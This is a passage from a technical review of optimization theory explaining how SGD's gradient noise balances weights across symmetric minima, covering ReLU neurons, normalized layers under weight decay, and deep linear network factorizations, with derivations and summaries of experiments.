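which is also convex in λ. The equilibrium minimizes this sum along the family. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang reach the same conclusion from the entropic loss, which contains both terms. They show that the entropic loss is either constant along a family or has at most one local minimum there.

"Quietest" here means the least noisy minimum within one family. A network can have other minima with less noise that no symmetry connects to the current one, and this argument does not establish whether SGD finds them. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) compares all the global minima by minimizing the entropic loss, but leaves open how training would reach the minimizer.

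### Several symmetries at once

The theorem covers one generator at a time, but a ReLU network has one for every hidden neuron. Rescaling a neuron changes the noise in its incoming and outgoing weights. Neurons in the neighbouring layers share those weights, so the network has to satisfy a coupled system of conditions.

The generators of different neurons are all diagonal, so with one λ per neuron, each term of TrΣ is an exponential of a linear combination of the λs. A sum of such terms is convex in all the λs together, so any point where every neuron balances is a joint minimum of the noise. The same family therefore cannot contain a second, noisier equilibrium. However, the one-generator theorem does not guarantee that a joint equilibrium lies at finite weights.

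For a product of two matrices, UW, the condition must hold for every symmetric matrix K. This determines the solution only up to a rotation of the hidden units. A rotation doesn't change the size of the gradients or the weights, so neither noise nor weight decay can select one rotation over another. This is why the general solution Ziyin and colleagues derive for two linear layers contains an arbitrary orthogonal matrix.

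### What the convergence result assumes

Each family has its own attractive equilibrium, but this does not prove that SGD reaches one, because noise keeps pushing the weights from one family to its neighbours. Let C* be the value of C at the equilibrium of the family the weights are currently on. Convergence depends on how fast C approaches C* and on how C* itself moves.

The speed is easy to calculate for a rescaling. Let a* and b* be the two groups of weights at the equilibrium, s the noise variance that each group has there, and x = e^{2λ*}, where λ* is the remaining distance. Inserting the scaling of the noise and the weights gives

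dC/dt = 2σ²s · (1 + x)/(‖a*‖² + x‖b*‖²) · (C* − C).

The fraction lies between 1/‖a*‖² and 1/‖b*‖² for every x. So if C* is fixed, the gap closes exponentially, at a rate between 2σ²s/‖a*‖² and 2σ²s/‖b*‖². In the two-weight network, s = 4 and both weights have size 1, so both bounds equal 8σ², the rate found earlier.

Ziyin and colleagues state a bound of this kind for a general generator. They assume that the ratio of noise to squared weights at the equilibrium stays above a positive constant c₀, in the directions with positive eigenvalues and in those with negative eigenvalues separately. The gap then closes at a rate of at least σ²c₀, up to a constant factor. (Their proof treats a negative term as positive. With eigenvalues +1 and −1 the calculation above repairs the argument, but with eigenvalues of different sizes the bound can fail far from the equilibrium.)

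The result requires a lower bound on the noise. If the noise falls toward zero as the network fits its training data, the rate falls too, and C may stop well short of C*. The result also doesn't cover normalized weights without weight decay, because they have no finite equilibrium.

A second assumption is that C* is constant. The mean squared gap between C and C* then goes to zero. Ziyin and colleagues also treat the case where C* follows a Brownian motion with constant drift. In that case C lags behind C*, and the mean squared gap stays bounded but does not go to zero. The bound is tighter when C* moves more slowly or the gradient noise is stronger.

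For the moving target, they also prove that the gap becomes negligible relative to C*. This is weaker than it sounds, because a drifting Brownian motion moves ever further from zero, so a bounded gap becomes small relative to it even if the gap never shrinks. C* should settle late in training, and then the relevant result is that C stays within a bounded distance of it.

Ziyin and colleagues assume the Brownian motion rather than deriving it from SGD. The assumption is unnecessary for the two-weight network, because for any nonzero product uw the noise balances where u and w have equal magnitude, so C* = 0 however the product fluctuates. In larger networks, C* usually depends on what the network has learned so far and moves during training. But Ziyin and colleagues prove that λ* varies smoothly with the weights where the equilibrium is unique and Σ also varies smoothly with them, so small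 fluctuations of the weights cause only small changes in C*.

### Discrete steps balance only on average

The results so far use the continuous model of SGD, in which C has no random term. For SGD with finite steps, the expected change in C over one step is ½η²Tr[MA], where M = E[ggᵀ] and g is the minibatch gradient. A minibatch loss has the same symmetry as the loss on a single example, so minibatch gradients also scale by e^{−λA}. The proof still holds with M in place of Σ, and each family again has one point where the expected change is zero, with the same exceptions.

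Weight decay also has an exact discrete form. One step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2ηγ before subtracting ηg, and since g is perpendicular to Aθ,

new C = (1 − 2ηγ)² · old C + ½η²gᵀAg.

When ηγ is small, setting the expected change to zero at a minimum of L gives back 4γC = σ²Tr[ΣA].

The discrete theorem covers full-batch GD as well, but there M is zero at every minimum, so the condition selects none of them.

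In SGD, C can still change randomly when its expected change is zero. The two-weight network is an exception because gᵀAg is proportional to w² − u² for every minibatch, so no step changes C at (1, 1). In most networks, the changes cancel only on average. For instance, an example that has a large input but barely activates a ReLU neuron can produce a much larger gradient in the neuron's incoming weights than in its outgoing ones. A minibatch dominated by such examples moves C in one direction, and other minibatches move it back.

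Ziyin and colleagues offer only what they call an educated guess that the resulting motion is "something like a Brownian motion trapped in a local potential well". A rough estimate gives the size of the fluctuations. Each step changes C by a random amount of order η², and the pull back to equilibrium removes a fraction of the gap that is also of order η². Random changes therefore accumulate over about 1/η² steps before the pull cancels them. The sum of independent changes typically grows as the square root of their number, so the typical fluctuation is of order η² × 1/η = η. Smaller learning rates should thus bring C closer to its equilibrium value, although it takes far more steps to approach it.

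### The weights keep moving when C has settled

Each equilibrium condition fixes one number, while a network may have millions of weights. The gradient noise is balanced at equilibrium but still present, so SGD keeps pushing the weights back and forth across the valley. The weights can also move in flat directions that leave C unchanged, such as rotations of the hidden units or directions that don't come from a symmetry.

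*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) describes such movement in trained networks. The weights keep moving long after performance has levelled off, and the distance they travel grows as a power of the number of steps. The paper attributes this motion to the training hyperparameters, the structure of the noise and the curvature of the loss at the end of training, and compares its predictions with a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet.

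An experiment on noise equilibrium therefore has to measure C, or the noise in the two groups of weights, averaged over many steps. Two runs can have the same values for these quantities while their individual weights differ and keep changing.

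## ReLU neurons and normalized layers

Gradient noise normally brings a ReLU neuron to a finite equilibrium, whereas weights that feed into a normalization layer have one only with weight decay. In both cases, one can calculate the equilibrium and how it depends on the data and training settings.

### Noise balance in a ReLU neuron

Consider a neuron with d_in incoming weights w and d_out outgoing weights u, in a two-layer network with squared-error loss. Let r be the vector of errors at the network's outputs. On examples that activate the neuron (wᵀx > 0), the gradient is 2(wᵀx)r in u and 2(u·r)x in w. On all other examples both gradients are zero. At a minimum, the noise in the two groups is therefore equal when

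E[‖r‖²(wᵀx)²] = E[(u·r)²‖x‖²],

where both averages run over the active examples.

Suppose that the network has learned everything predictable about the targets, so that r is pure label noise, isotropic and independent of x. Suppose also that the inputs are independent Gaussians with unit variance. The condition then reduces to

‖u‖²/d_out = ‖w‖²/d_in.

At equilibrium, a neuron's individual incoming and outgoing weights are typically the same size, so the two weight vectors have equal norms only if the neuron has as many outputs as inputs. With 100 inputs and one output, the incoming vector is ten times as long as the outgoing one. If both start with norm 1, the incoming weights have 100 times as much noise, and the norms drift to about 3.16 and 0.32. Gradient flow would have kept the norms equal, and weight decay on its own would have equalized them even if they had started out different.

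If the inputs have unequal variances, the ratio ‖u‖²/‖w‖² equals d_out times the share of the total input variance along w. A neuron whose incoming weights lie along a low-variance direction therefore ends up with large incoming weights and small outgoing ones.

### The law of balance

Ziyin, Li and Ueda wrote the drift for any rescaling symmetry in a form that makes this dependence explicit. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, their "law of balance" is

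d/dt(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) = −(η/S)(uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w).

The matrices C₁ and C₂ are covariances of the derivatives of the per-sample loss with respect to the products uᵢwₖ. The term uᵀC₁u is the noise in the incoming weights w, and wᵀC₂w is the noise in the outgoing weights u. When u has a large norm, w is noisier, and this noise increases the norm of w until the two terms match. The ratio ‖u‖²/‖w‖² then lies between λ_min(C₂)/λ_max(C₁) and λ_max(C₂)/λ_min(C₁), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The norms need to be equal only in special cases.

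The equilibrium could still lie at infinity if one of the two noise terms vanished. Ziyin, Li and Ueda show that this cannot happen in two-layer ReLU networks with squared error, provided that the inputs vary in every direction and the label noise affects every output and is independent of the inputs. Both matrices then have full rank for every neuron that is active on some of the data. A "dead" neuron, which no example activates, has no gradient and so does not drift.

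They tested the law on a network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs, trained to reproduce Gaussian inputs from noisy targets. They tracked how one whole weight matrix was rescaled relative to the other. The two noise terms became equal, while the norms became close but not equal. This favours equal noise over equal norms, but only weakly, because a network with as many outputs as inputs should end up with similar norms under either rule. A network with different numbers of inputs and outputs would have distinguished the two rules more clearly.

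If u and w are single numbers, the two rules are the same, and noise and weight decay both shrink |u² − w²| exponentially. Ziyin, Li and Ueda conclude that the implicit bias of SGD is equivalent to weight decay. This equivalence fails for the neuron with 100 inputs, so it does not extend to vectors.

### An exact stationary distribution

The law of balance fixes the position within a family, but SGD also fluctuates from one family to another. For one class of networks, Ziyin, Li and Ueda derived the complete long-run distribution of the weights in the continuous model of SGD. Each network has one input x and one output, connected by parallel chains of weights with no activation functions. The product of the weights along chain i is vᵢ, and the network computes vx, where v is the sum of the vᵢ. These networks closely resemble diagonal linear networks, a standard model in the theory of deep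 learning.

The solution works by removing unknowns. Within each chain, the law of balance makes all the weights equal in magnitude. Across chains, all the nonzero products end up with the same sign. With two weights per chain, the ratios between the products also stay constant, and with more weights per chain the products become equal. Only v remains random. For two weights per chain and positive v, it follows

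dv = 4v[E[xy] − E[x²]v + (η/S)g(v)] dt + 4v√(ηg(v)/S) dW,

where g(v) = Var[vx² − xy] measures the gradient noise. The stationary density of this equation is

p(v) ∝ v^(−3/2) g(v)^(−1) exp(−(S/2η) ∫ (E[x²]v − E[xy])/(v g(v)) dv).

The density does not depend on the network's width. It has several properties that the density for a one-layer linear model, which learns v directly, does not share.

**Collapse at high noise.** Both terms of the equation for dv are proportional to v, so near zero each step multiplies v by a random factor. Repeated multiplication can shrink a number even if the average factor is above one. For example, alternating factors of 1.6 and 0.5 average 1.05 but multiply to 0.8. Whether v shrinks depends on the average change in ln v, and Itô's lemma gives the rate of that change near zero as 4(E[xy] − (η/S)Var[xy]). If E[xy] is positive and η/S exceeds E[xy]/Var[xy], the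 rate is negative and every weight goes to zero.

In the two-weight network with y = x + ε, where x and ε are Gaussian with unit variance, this threshold is η/S = ⅓. A batch of two would need a learning rate of ⅔ to reach it, but GD is already unstable at the balanced minimum when the learning rate is above ½. With label noise of variance 100, the threshold falls to about 0.01, so the collapse can occur at ordinary settings, such as a batch of 32 with a learning rate of about 0.3.

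As η/S approaches the threshold from below, the distribution concentrates at zero, so stronger noise makes the weights fluctuate less. Ziyin, Li and Ueda call this "fluctuation inversion".

If x and y are positively correlated, v never settles at a negative value in the two-layer model, whereas a one-layer model can fluctuate below zero. In a simulation with tanh activations, which have only an approximate rescaling symmetry, the one-layer model sometimes learned the wrong sign and the two-layer model never did.

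For large v, the density falls as v^(−7/2) regardless of the data, learning rate η or batch size S. With m weights per chain, it falls as v^(−(5 − 3/m)). The expected loss therefore stays finite at any noise strength. In linear regression, by contrast, the exponent depends on η/S, and the expected loss becomes infinite once η/S reaches E[x²]/Var[x²].

The density peaks slightly away from the minimum of the loss. In the two-weight example, the peak is at about 1 − 3η/S, or 0.97 for a learning rate η of 0.01 and a batch size S of one. The noise thus moves the weights slightly across families as well as along them, which biases the function itself.

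The stationary distribution is not unique, because weights that start at exactly zero stay there.

### Minibatch noise and simple diffusion

Physicists often model a noisy system by adding isotropic noise, random kicks whose size is the same in every direction and at every position. Ziyin, Li and Ueda compared isotropic noise with minibatch noise on the two-weight network. GD conserved u² − w², SGD drove it to zero, and GD with isotropic noise made it spread without limit. After 500 steps, SGD had settled, while the weights with isotropic noise were still diffusing along the hyperbola.

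Isotropic noise has a component along the family of equal-loss minima, where no gradient opposes it. Under this noise, the stationary density of the weights would be proportional to exp(−L/τ) for some temperature τ, so the density would be constant along the valley floor. The valley narrows as it runs outward, but too slowly for the total probability to be finite. Minibatch noise has no component along the family, so it produces a steady drift in that direction but no diffusion.

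This matters for methods that treat successive SGD weights as samples from a Bayesian posterior, which normally gives every region of weight space some probability. SGD ends up on the lines |u| = |w|, which have zero area, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, is infinite. But weights in the same family make identical predictions, so a poor match between weights doesn't by itself imply a poor match between predictions.

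### Weights before a normalization layer

Since the generator of normalized weights is the identity, noise increases ½‖θ‖² at the rate σ²TrΣ. Write N for the norm ‖θ‖, and T for the value of TrΣ at norm 1 in the same direction. Gradients scale as 1/N, so TrΣ = T/N² and

d(½N²)/dt = σ²T/N².

Multiplying both sides by 4N² turns the left side into the derivative of N⁴. If T is constant, then

N⁴ = N₀⁴ + 4σ²Tt = N₀⁴ + 2η²Tn/S

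after n steps. With η = 0.1, S = 100 and T = 6.4, the norm takes about 11,700 steps to grow from 1 to 2, and another 187,500 to grow from 2 to 4.

Ziyin and colleagues saw the norm grow under SGD but not under GD in two small tanh networks trained on simple Gaussian data. The first network divides both layers by the norm of the incoming weights w, so its output is unchanged only if both layers grow by the same factor. The second divides each layer by its own norm, so each layer has a separate symmetry. Under SGD, both layers of the second network grew, as the separate symmetries require, while in the first network either layer alone could grow or shrink.

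The norm has no effect on what a normalized network computes, but it determines how fast the network learns. At norm N the gradient is 1/N times its size at norm 1, and a step of given length turns a vector of length N through an angle proportional to 1/N. The direction therefore moves as if the norm were 1 and the learning rate were

η_eff = η/N²,

the effective learning rate. Without weight decay it falls towards √(S/(2Tn)), which doesn't contain η at all. Raising the learning rate makes the norm grow faster, and in the long run the two effects cancel.

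### The equilibrium norm under weight decay

Weight decay adds −2γN² to the rate of change of ½N². Setting the total to zero gives 2γN² = σ²T/N², or

‖θ‖⁴ = ηT/(4γS).

With the numbers above and γ = 0.0001, the right side is 0.64/0.04 = 16, so the equilibrium norm is 2. The effective learning rate there is 0.1/4 = 0.025. In general it is

η_eff = 2√(ηγS/T),

so it depends on the learning rate and the weight decay only through their product. Raising η to 0.4 and lowering γ to 0.000025 doubles the norm to 4 but leaves the effective rate at 0.025.

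The angle through which the weights turn in each step is simpler still. A tangential step of relative length φ lengthens the vector by a fraction φ²/2, by Pythagoras's theorem, while weight decay shortens it by a fraction 2ηγ. The two cancel when

φ = 2√(ηγ),

whatever the data and the batch size. In the example the weights turn by about 0.0063 radians, or 0.36 degrees, per step.

Without the noise there is no equilibrium, and weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which raises the effective learning rate until training becomes unstable. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) shows this with full-batch GD on 1,000 images. The network reached 100 percent training accuracy but couldn't stay there, and its loss kept swinging between low and high while weight decay was on.

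In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) tested the fourth-root law on a small ResNet-18 image classifier. They modified it so that its output didn't depend on the norm of its weights, and trained it for a million steps at each of many learning rates and weight decays. The measured norms followed the law closely except when the learning rate and weight decay were both large. At those settings, the full-batch gradient, which the continuous model leaves out, also pushes the weights outward. Using the law requires measuring T, however, because the noise level varied between runs, mainly with the product of learning rate and weight decay.

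### The intrinsic learning rate

Li, Lyu and Arora call this product the intrinsic learning rate. They write weight decay as multiplication by 1 − ηλ at each step, so their λ is 2γ and the intrinsic rate is ηλ = 2ηγ. It also sets the time to equilibrium. Including weight decay in the growth law gives

d(N⁴)/dt = −8γN⁴ + 4σ²T,

so N⁴ closes its gap to equilibrium exponentially, with a time constant of 1/(8ηγ) steps, or 12,500 in the example. (One line of their paper inverts the limiting effective rate, but their lemma agrees that it is proportional to √(ηλ).)

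This explains why, in image training, the error often drops when the learning rate is cut and then slowly rises again. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example immediately lowers the effective rate from 0.025 to 0.0025. The norm then shrinks from 2 to about 1.12 as it approaches its new equilibrium, and the effective rate climbs back to 0.0079, so the lasting reduction is a factor of √10 instead of 10.

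Li, Lyu and Arora also noticed that training and test errors stopped changing on average soon after the weight norm did. Their fast equilibrium conjecture is that the distribution of a normalized network's outputs settles in about 1/(ηλ) steps and doesn't depend on earlier training. Classical bounds on the time the weights themselves take to settle grow exponentially as the learning rate falls.

In one test, they trained a small network on handwritten digits under three schedules, with 500 runs of each. One schedule was constant, another began with four times the learning rate, and the third began with four times the weight decay. The last two halved the raised setting every 40 epochs (passes over the data), so all three had the same intrinsic rate from epoch 81. From then on their average errors nearly coincided, including during a final phase with no weight decay and a lower learning rate.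 In another test, on the VGG16 image network, they divided η by ten and multiplied λ by ten, which moved the effective rate away from equilibrium without changing the intrinsic rate. The time it took to return to equilibrium was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ).

The weights don't reach a comparable equilibrium, since the distance between a run's successive weights kept growing. However, averaging two networks from the same run raised test accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which suggests that a run stays within one region of the loss landscape.

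### Proofs of fast equilibrium

Two proofs of the conjecture appeared in 2022, each with restrictive assumptions. One required isolated minima and isotropic noise, neither of which fits a network with families of equal-loss solutions. The other allowed connected sets of minima but assumed a single basin, a region from which gradient flow leads to the same connected set. It also assumed analytic functions, which power series describe locally.

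Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, removed these assumptions. Their proof still requires scale invariance, smooth sets of minima with positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to them, and noise that can move the weights in every direction along them. They prove that, for small ηλ, the continuous model approaches an equilibrium on the conjectured timescale from all but a small fraction of starting directions.

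Their result also limits the conjecture's claim about history. Each basin has its own equilibrium, and the weights stay in the basin where they started for an exponentially long time. Two runs that begin in different basins can therefore settle into different distributions, which would merge only after far more training than is practical.

### Weight norms in current language models

Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient size and applies weight decay separately. The length U of its update therefore hardly depends on the norm of the weights. Each step adds about η²U² to N² and weight decay removes 2ηλN², which gives

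N = U√(η/(2λ)).

The norm now follows a square root instead of a fourth root, but the weights still turn by √(2ηλ) per step, as with SGD. This calculation assumes that successive updates are uncorrelated and perpendicular to the weights. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) says that such a model doesn't accurately predict how norms change during training, partly because gradients change rapidly at the start, but that its equilibrium values are informative.

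Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, tested how much of the norm comes from noise. They fed AdamW purely random gradients, using the learning-rate schedule and weight decay of a real language-model run, and compared the norm of the final output matrix with its norm in the real run. The two curves coincided under strong weight decay and stayed close under weak decay. They no longer matched when the equilibrium norm was set very low and the layer had no other way to adjust its scale, because the gradient of the loss raised the norm above the noise equilibrium.

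They regard the equilibrium norm as a harmful artifact because the training settings, rather than the data, determine it. Their remedy multiplies each row and column of a matrix by a learnable number, which improved downstream results about as much as switching from Adam to the newer optimizer Muon. The remedy can create new rescaling symmetries, since one multiplier can grow while another shrinks. Without weight decay, the multipliers drifted and their norms grew without bound. A light weight decay stopped the drift.

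*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hyperball, a method that fixes the weight norm directly instead of using weight decay to control it. Hyperball returns each weight matrix to its initial norm after every step and fixes the length of the update, so the learning rate directly controls the angle by which the weights rotate. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 percent more data to match Muon with Hyperball, compared with about 10 percent more to match Muon with weight decay. The best learning rate also varied less across widths and depths, by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 with weight decay. These gains are consistent with the view that weight decay works in normalized layers mainly by controlling the angle, though Hyperball also changes how the norm and angle evolve early in training,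 before they reach any equilibrium.

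## Products of weight matrices: the factorization that SGD selects

For two layers with no activation between them, the symmetry (UB)(B⁻¹W) = UW, where B is any invertible matrix, allows many more factorizations than rescaling single neurons does. Gradient noise selects one of them, up to a rotation of the hidden units, and for linear networks this factorization has an explicit formula.

### The drift of a whole matrix

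Let the network have d_x inputs, d hidden units and d_y outputs. Gradient flow conserves ½Tr[K(UᵀU − WWᵀ)] for each symmetric d × d matrix K. There are d(d + 1)/2 independent choices of K, or 820 with 40 hidden units. It is easier to follow the single matrix that contains all these quantities:

D = UᵀU − WWᵀ

Let G be the gradient of the minibatch loss with respect to the product UW. By the chain rule, the gradient is GWᵀ in U and UᵀG in W. One SGD step therefore changes the two halves of D by

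UᵀU: −η(UᵀGWᵀ + WGᵀU) + η²WGᵀGWᵀ

WWᵀ: −η(UᵀGWᵀ + WGᵀU) + η²UᵀGGᵀU.

The terms of order η are identical, so they cancel in the difference:

ΔD = η²(WGᵀGWᵀ − UᵀGGᵀU)

This is the matrix version of the one-step formula for C, and it is just as exact. It holds whenever the loss depends on U and W only through their product, as it does for the query and key weights of an attention layer.

With squared error and a single example, G = −2rxᵀ, where r = y − UWx is the vector of output errors. Averaging over minibatches of S examples at a minimum of the loss gives

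dD/dt = (4η/S)(WΓ_W Wᵀ − UᵀΓ_U U),

with Γ_W = E[‖r‖²xxᵀ] and Γ_U = E[‖x‖²rrᵀ]. The first matrix measures how the inputs vary, with more weight on examples that the network predicts badly. The second measures how the errors vary, with more weight on examples with large inputs. The drift stops where

WΓ_W Wᵀ = UᵀΓ_U U,

which is the equilibrium condition that Ziyin and colleagues derive by going through the matrices K one pair of hidden units at a time.

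Weight decay adds −4γD to the drift. The condition keeps its form if one adds (γS/η)I to both Γ matrices, where I is the identity matrix. (The published theorem has 2γ in place of γS/η, but its proof retains the learning rate.)

### The condition at a global minimum

Suppose that the targets are y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and the label noise ε has mean zero and is independent of x. Write Σ_x and Σ_ε for the covariances of the inputs and the label noise, which are different from the gradient noise covariance Σ. At a global minimum UW = V, so the error r is just ε. Independence then splits each average into a product:

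Γ_W = Tr[Σ_ε] Σ_x and Γ_U = Tr[Σ_x] Σ_ε

Dividing the equilibrium condition by both traces gives

W Σ̄_x Wᵀ = Uᵀ Σ̄_ε U,

where a bar means that the covariance has been divided by its trace.

The hidden units compute Wx, so WΣ_xWᵀ is the covariance of their activations. Backpropagation sends the errors back to the hidden units as Uᵀε, so UᵀΣ_εU is the covariance of these error signals. At equilibrium, the two covariances are proportional. Hidden units with more variable activations therefore receive more variable errors, and two units with uncorrelated activations receive uncorrelated errors.

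Dividing by the traces means that only the shape of each covariance matters. Doubling the variance of all the label noise does not change the equilibrium, but making one output noisier than the others does.

### Unequal numbers of inputs and outputs

If the inputs are isotropic and so is the label noise, Σ̄_x is I/d_x and Σ̄_ε is I/d_y. The condition becomes

WWᵀ/d_x = UᵀU/d_y.

Taking the trace of both sides shows that the sums of squared entries, ‖W‖² and ‖U‖², are in the ratio d_x to d_y. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, ‖W‖² is ten times ‖U‖². As in a single ReLU neuron, the average squared weight is the same in both layers.

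Weight decay without noise instead selects the factorization of V with the smallest ‖U‖² + ‖W‖², where the two norms are equal. Gradient flow does not select a particular ratio, because D keeps its initial value. The table compares the outcomes for 100 inputs, 10 outputs, 10 hidden units and a target matrix V whose ten singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions) all equal 1.

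| Training | ‖U‖² | ‖W‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow from very small weights | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient flow from W = 0 and U twice an orthogonal matrix | 42.4 | 2.4 |
| Weak weight decay, no gradient noise | 10 | 10 |
| SGD with isotropic label noise, no weight decay | 3.2 | 31.6 |

When noise and weight decay act together, the ratio lies between their separate values. For inputs and label noise of unit variance, it is

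‖W‖²/‖U‖² = (100 + γS/η)/(10 + γS/η).

With γ = 0.0001, η = 0.1 and S = 100, the ratio is 9.9, so the noise almost entirely determines the outcome. Lowering η to 0.001 and raising S to 1,000 reduces the ratio to 1.8.

### How the layers divide the target

The equilibrium condition has an explicit solution for any covariances. Define rescaled layers W′ = W Σ̄_x^½ and U′ = Σ̄_ε^½ U. The condition then reads W′W′ᵀ = U′ᵀU′, which is ordinary balance between the layers, and their product is

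V′ = Σ̄_ε^½ V Σ̄_x^½.

It follows that U′U′ᵀ is the square root of V′V′ᵀ, so each layer's singular values are the square roots of those of V′. The noise divides the target equally between the layers, but only when the inputs are measured in units of their own variation and the outputs in units of their label noise.

The solution also limits each layer's rank, the number of independent directions it uses. If the label noise affects every output and the inputs vary in every direction, U and W both have the same rank as V. Plain gradient descent can leave W with extra directions that U maps to zero. These don't affect the function, but they add noise to the gradient of U, and the drift shrinks them towards zero. Within a symmetric family, the layers reach this lower rank only in the limit, because multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes the rank.

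With a single output, V is a row vector vᵀ of rank one. At equilibrium, each hidden unit's incoming weights point along v, or along −v if its outgoing weight is negative, so all the units compute the same feature up to scale and sign. With a single input as well, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal magnitudes, and their product has the same sign in every unit. This explains why the parallel chains of two weights in the exactly solvable model all ended with products of the same sign.

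### Experiments with two layers

Ziyin and colleagues tested the condition on a network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden units and 30 outputs. The inputs were standard Gaussians, and the targets were the inputs plus independent Gaussian noise of unit variance. They tracked ten entries of the difference UᵀΓ_U U − WΓ_W Wᵀ during training. Under SGD, all ten moved close to zero, then fluctuated slightly around it. By the end of training, the two matrices matched entry by entry under SGD but not under GD.

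The approach to equilibrium looked almost exponential because both Γ matrices equal 30I at the minimum, which reduces the drift equation to dD/dt = −(120η/S)D. Every entry of D shrinks at the same rate, thirty times as fast as the imbalance in the two-weight network.

This run has as many outputs as inputs and isotropic noise, so it cannot distinguish equal noise from equal norms. Ziyin and colleagues therefore varied the label-noise covariance between runs, keeping the starting weights and training procedure the same. The SGD solutions agreed with the prediction throughout, while the GD solutions differed from it by more than a factor of ten.

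Another experiment separates noise from weight decay. Half of the 100 inputs had variance φ and the other half 2 − φ, while the label noise was isotropic and the network again learned to reproduce its input. For this task the explicit solution gives

‖W‖²/‖U‖² = 1/√(φ(2 − φ)),

which is 1 at φ = 1 and 1.67 at φ = 0.2. SGD reached equal norms only at φ = 1, as the formula requires, whereas GD with weight decay reached them at every φ. Adding a weight decay of 0.0001 to SGD hardly changed its solutions.

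On the same task, convergence to the predicted equilibrium was robust to changes in the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the network. The default learning rate was 0.1 and the default batch size 100. (The text describes the third variable as the width, but the figure caption defines it as the number of inputs and outputs, so the experiment may not have tested the hidden width separately.)

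### Deeper linear networks

A linear network with m layers computes W_m⋯W₁x. Each pair of neighbouring layers has its own matrix symmetry, and so its own equilibrium condition. Let F_i be the covariance of the activations after layer i, and P_i the covariance of the error signals that reach the same units from above. At the two ends, F₀ = Σ_x and P_m = Σ_ε. The condition for layers i and i + 1 is

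F_i / Tr F_{i−1} = P_i / Tr P_{i+1}.

This is the two-layer condition, except that the activations entering the pair replace the inputs and the errors backpropagated from later layers replace the label noise.

The forward and backward covariances are therefore proportional at every hidden layer. An inner layer (any layer except the first and last) maps F_{i−1} forward to F_i = W_i F_{i−1} W_iᵀ and P_i backward to P_{i−1} = W_iᵀ P_i W_i. For both maps to preserve the proportionality, W_iW_iᵀ must be a multiple of the identity on the directions the network uses. So each inner layer is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) multiplied by a constant, and it sets any unused directions to zero.

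The traces in the conditions for successive pairs then force the constant to be the same in all the inner layers. It is

c = (Tr S)^{1/m},

where S is the diagonal matrix of the singular values of V′. Ziyin and colleagues derived the solution, but their printed constants hold only when the traces of Σ_x and Σ_ε both equal the rank of V. Xu and colleagues give a version for arbitrary traces.

Since inner layers can only rotate and rescale, the first and last layers have to do everything else. They contain the unequal singular values of the target and all the adjustments for unequal input variances and label noise. If the inputs and the label noise are isotropic and V has rank k, the squared norms of the layers from first to last are in the ratio

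d_x : k : … : k : d_y.

In a four-layer network with the target from the table, where d_x = 100 and k = d_y = 10, the first layer has a squared norm of 56.2 and each of the other three has 5.6. Weight decay alone would give all four layers a squared norm of 10.

Xu and colleagues checked the outer layers by training three-layer networks with two inputs and two outputs, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 10. They compared the layers' condition numbers (the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its smallest). When the label noise had a standard deviation of 10 in both outputs, all the condition numbers became small. When the standard deviations were 10 and 0.1, the condition numbers rose mainly in the first and last layers, and the middle layer's remained stable. For this unequal noise, the formula predicts a condition number of 10 in the outer layers and 1 in the middle. In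 a related run, switching from SGD to GD stopped the drift in the network's sharpness.

Ziyin and colleagues also trained a deep linear network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, without weight decay. The inner layers converged to a common norm and the first and last layers to different ones, whether the initial norms were equal or random. The result from random norms is more informative, because gradient flow would have preserved the initial differences between neighbouring layers. The test goes beyond the theory's assumptions, since a linear network can't fit the digits well and its errors therefore depend on the input, so it supports the overall pattern of norms more than the exact formula.

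### Learning one singular value at a time

The equilibrium condition describes where training ends. Recent work covers parts of the path to it.

If a deep linear network starts with small weights, gradient flow learns the singular values of the target one after another, from largest to smallest. Between these events, the weights stay near a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss can still fall in some direction. The loss therefore follows a staircase, with a long plateau before each drop. Let p be the amount of one singular value s that the network has learned. For two balanced layers, isotropic inputs of unit variance and half the squared error as the loss, p obeys

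dp/dt = 2(s − p)p.

Growth is slow at first because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights. Starting from 0.001, p reaches half of a singular value of 1.0 at time 3.5, half of 0.7 at time 4.7, and half of 0.4 at time 7.5.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added gradient noise to this picture. They assumed that the layers stay balanced and that the singular directions of the target do not mix. In the continuous model of SGD, the variance of p then grows because of the noise at the rate

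(4η/S)(2(s − p)² + ν)p²

for two layers, where ν is the variance of the label noise in each output. Without label noise, this rate is zero both before the network has begun to learn the direction and after it has finished. It peaks at p = s/2, or at p = 0.6s with four layers. The noise along a direction therefore shows that the network is learning it. Label noise can hide this signal: with two layers, the peak disappears once ν exceeds s²/4.

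Tests of these results used networks with 12 units in every layer and a target with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. With batches of one example and a learning rate of 0.005, SGD learned the three values in the same order as GD but took longer. The noise along each direction peaked before the network had finished learning that direction, even though the weights were neither perfectly balanced nor perfectly aligned with the target. The continuous model matched this order but not the timing. In one comparison, it learned all three values in about 30 units of time, while SGD took about 200.

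Without label noise, SGD converged to the target's singular values, as GD does. With label noise, the learned values kept fluctuating around the target. According to the theory, the variance of these fluctuations is about (η/S)νs for two layers.

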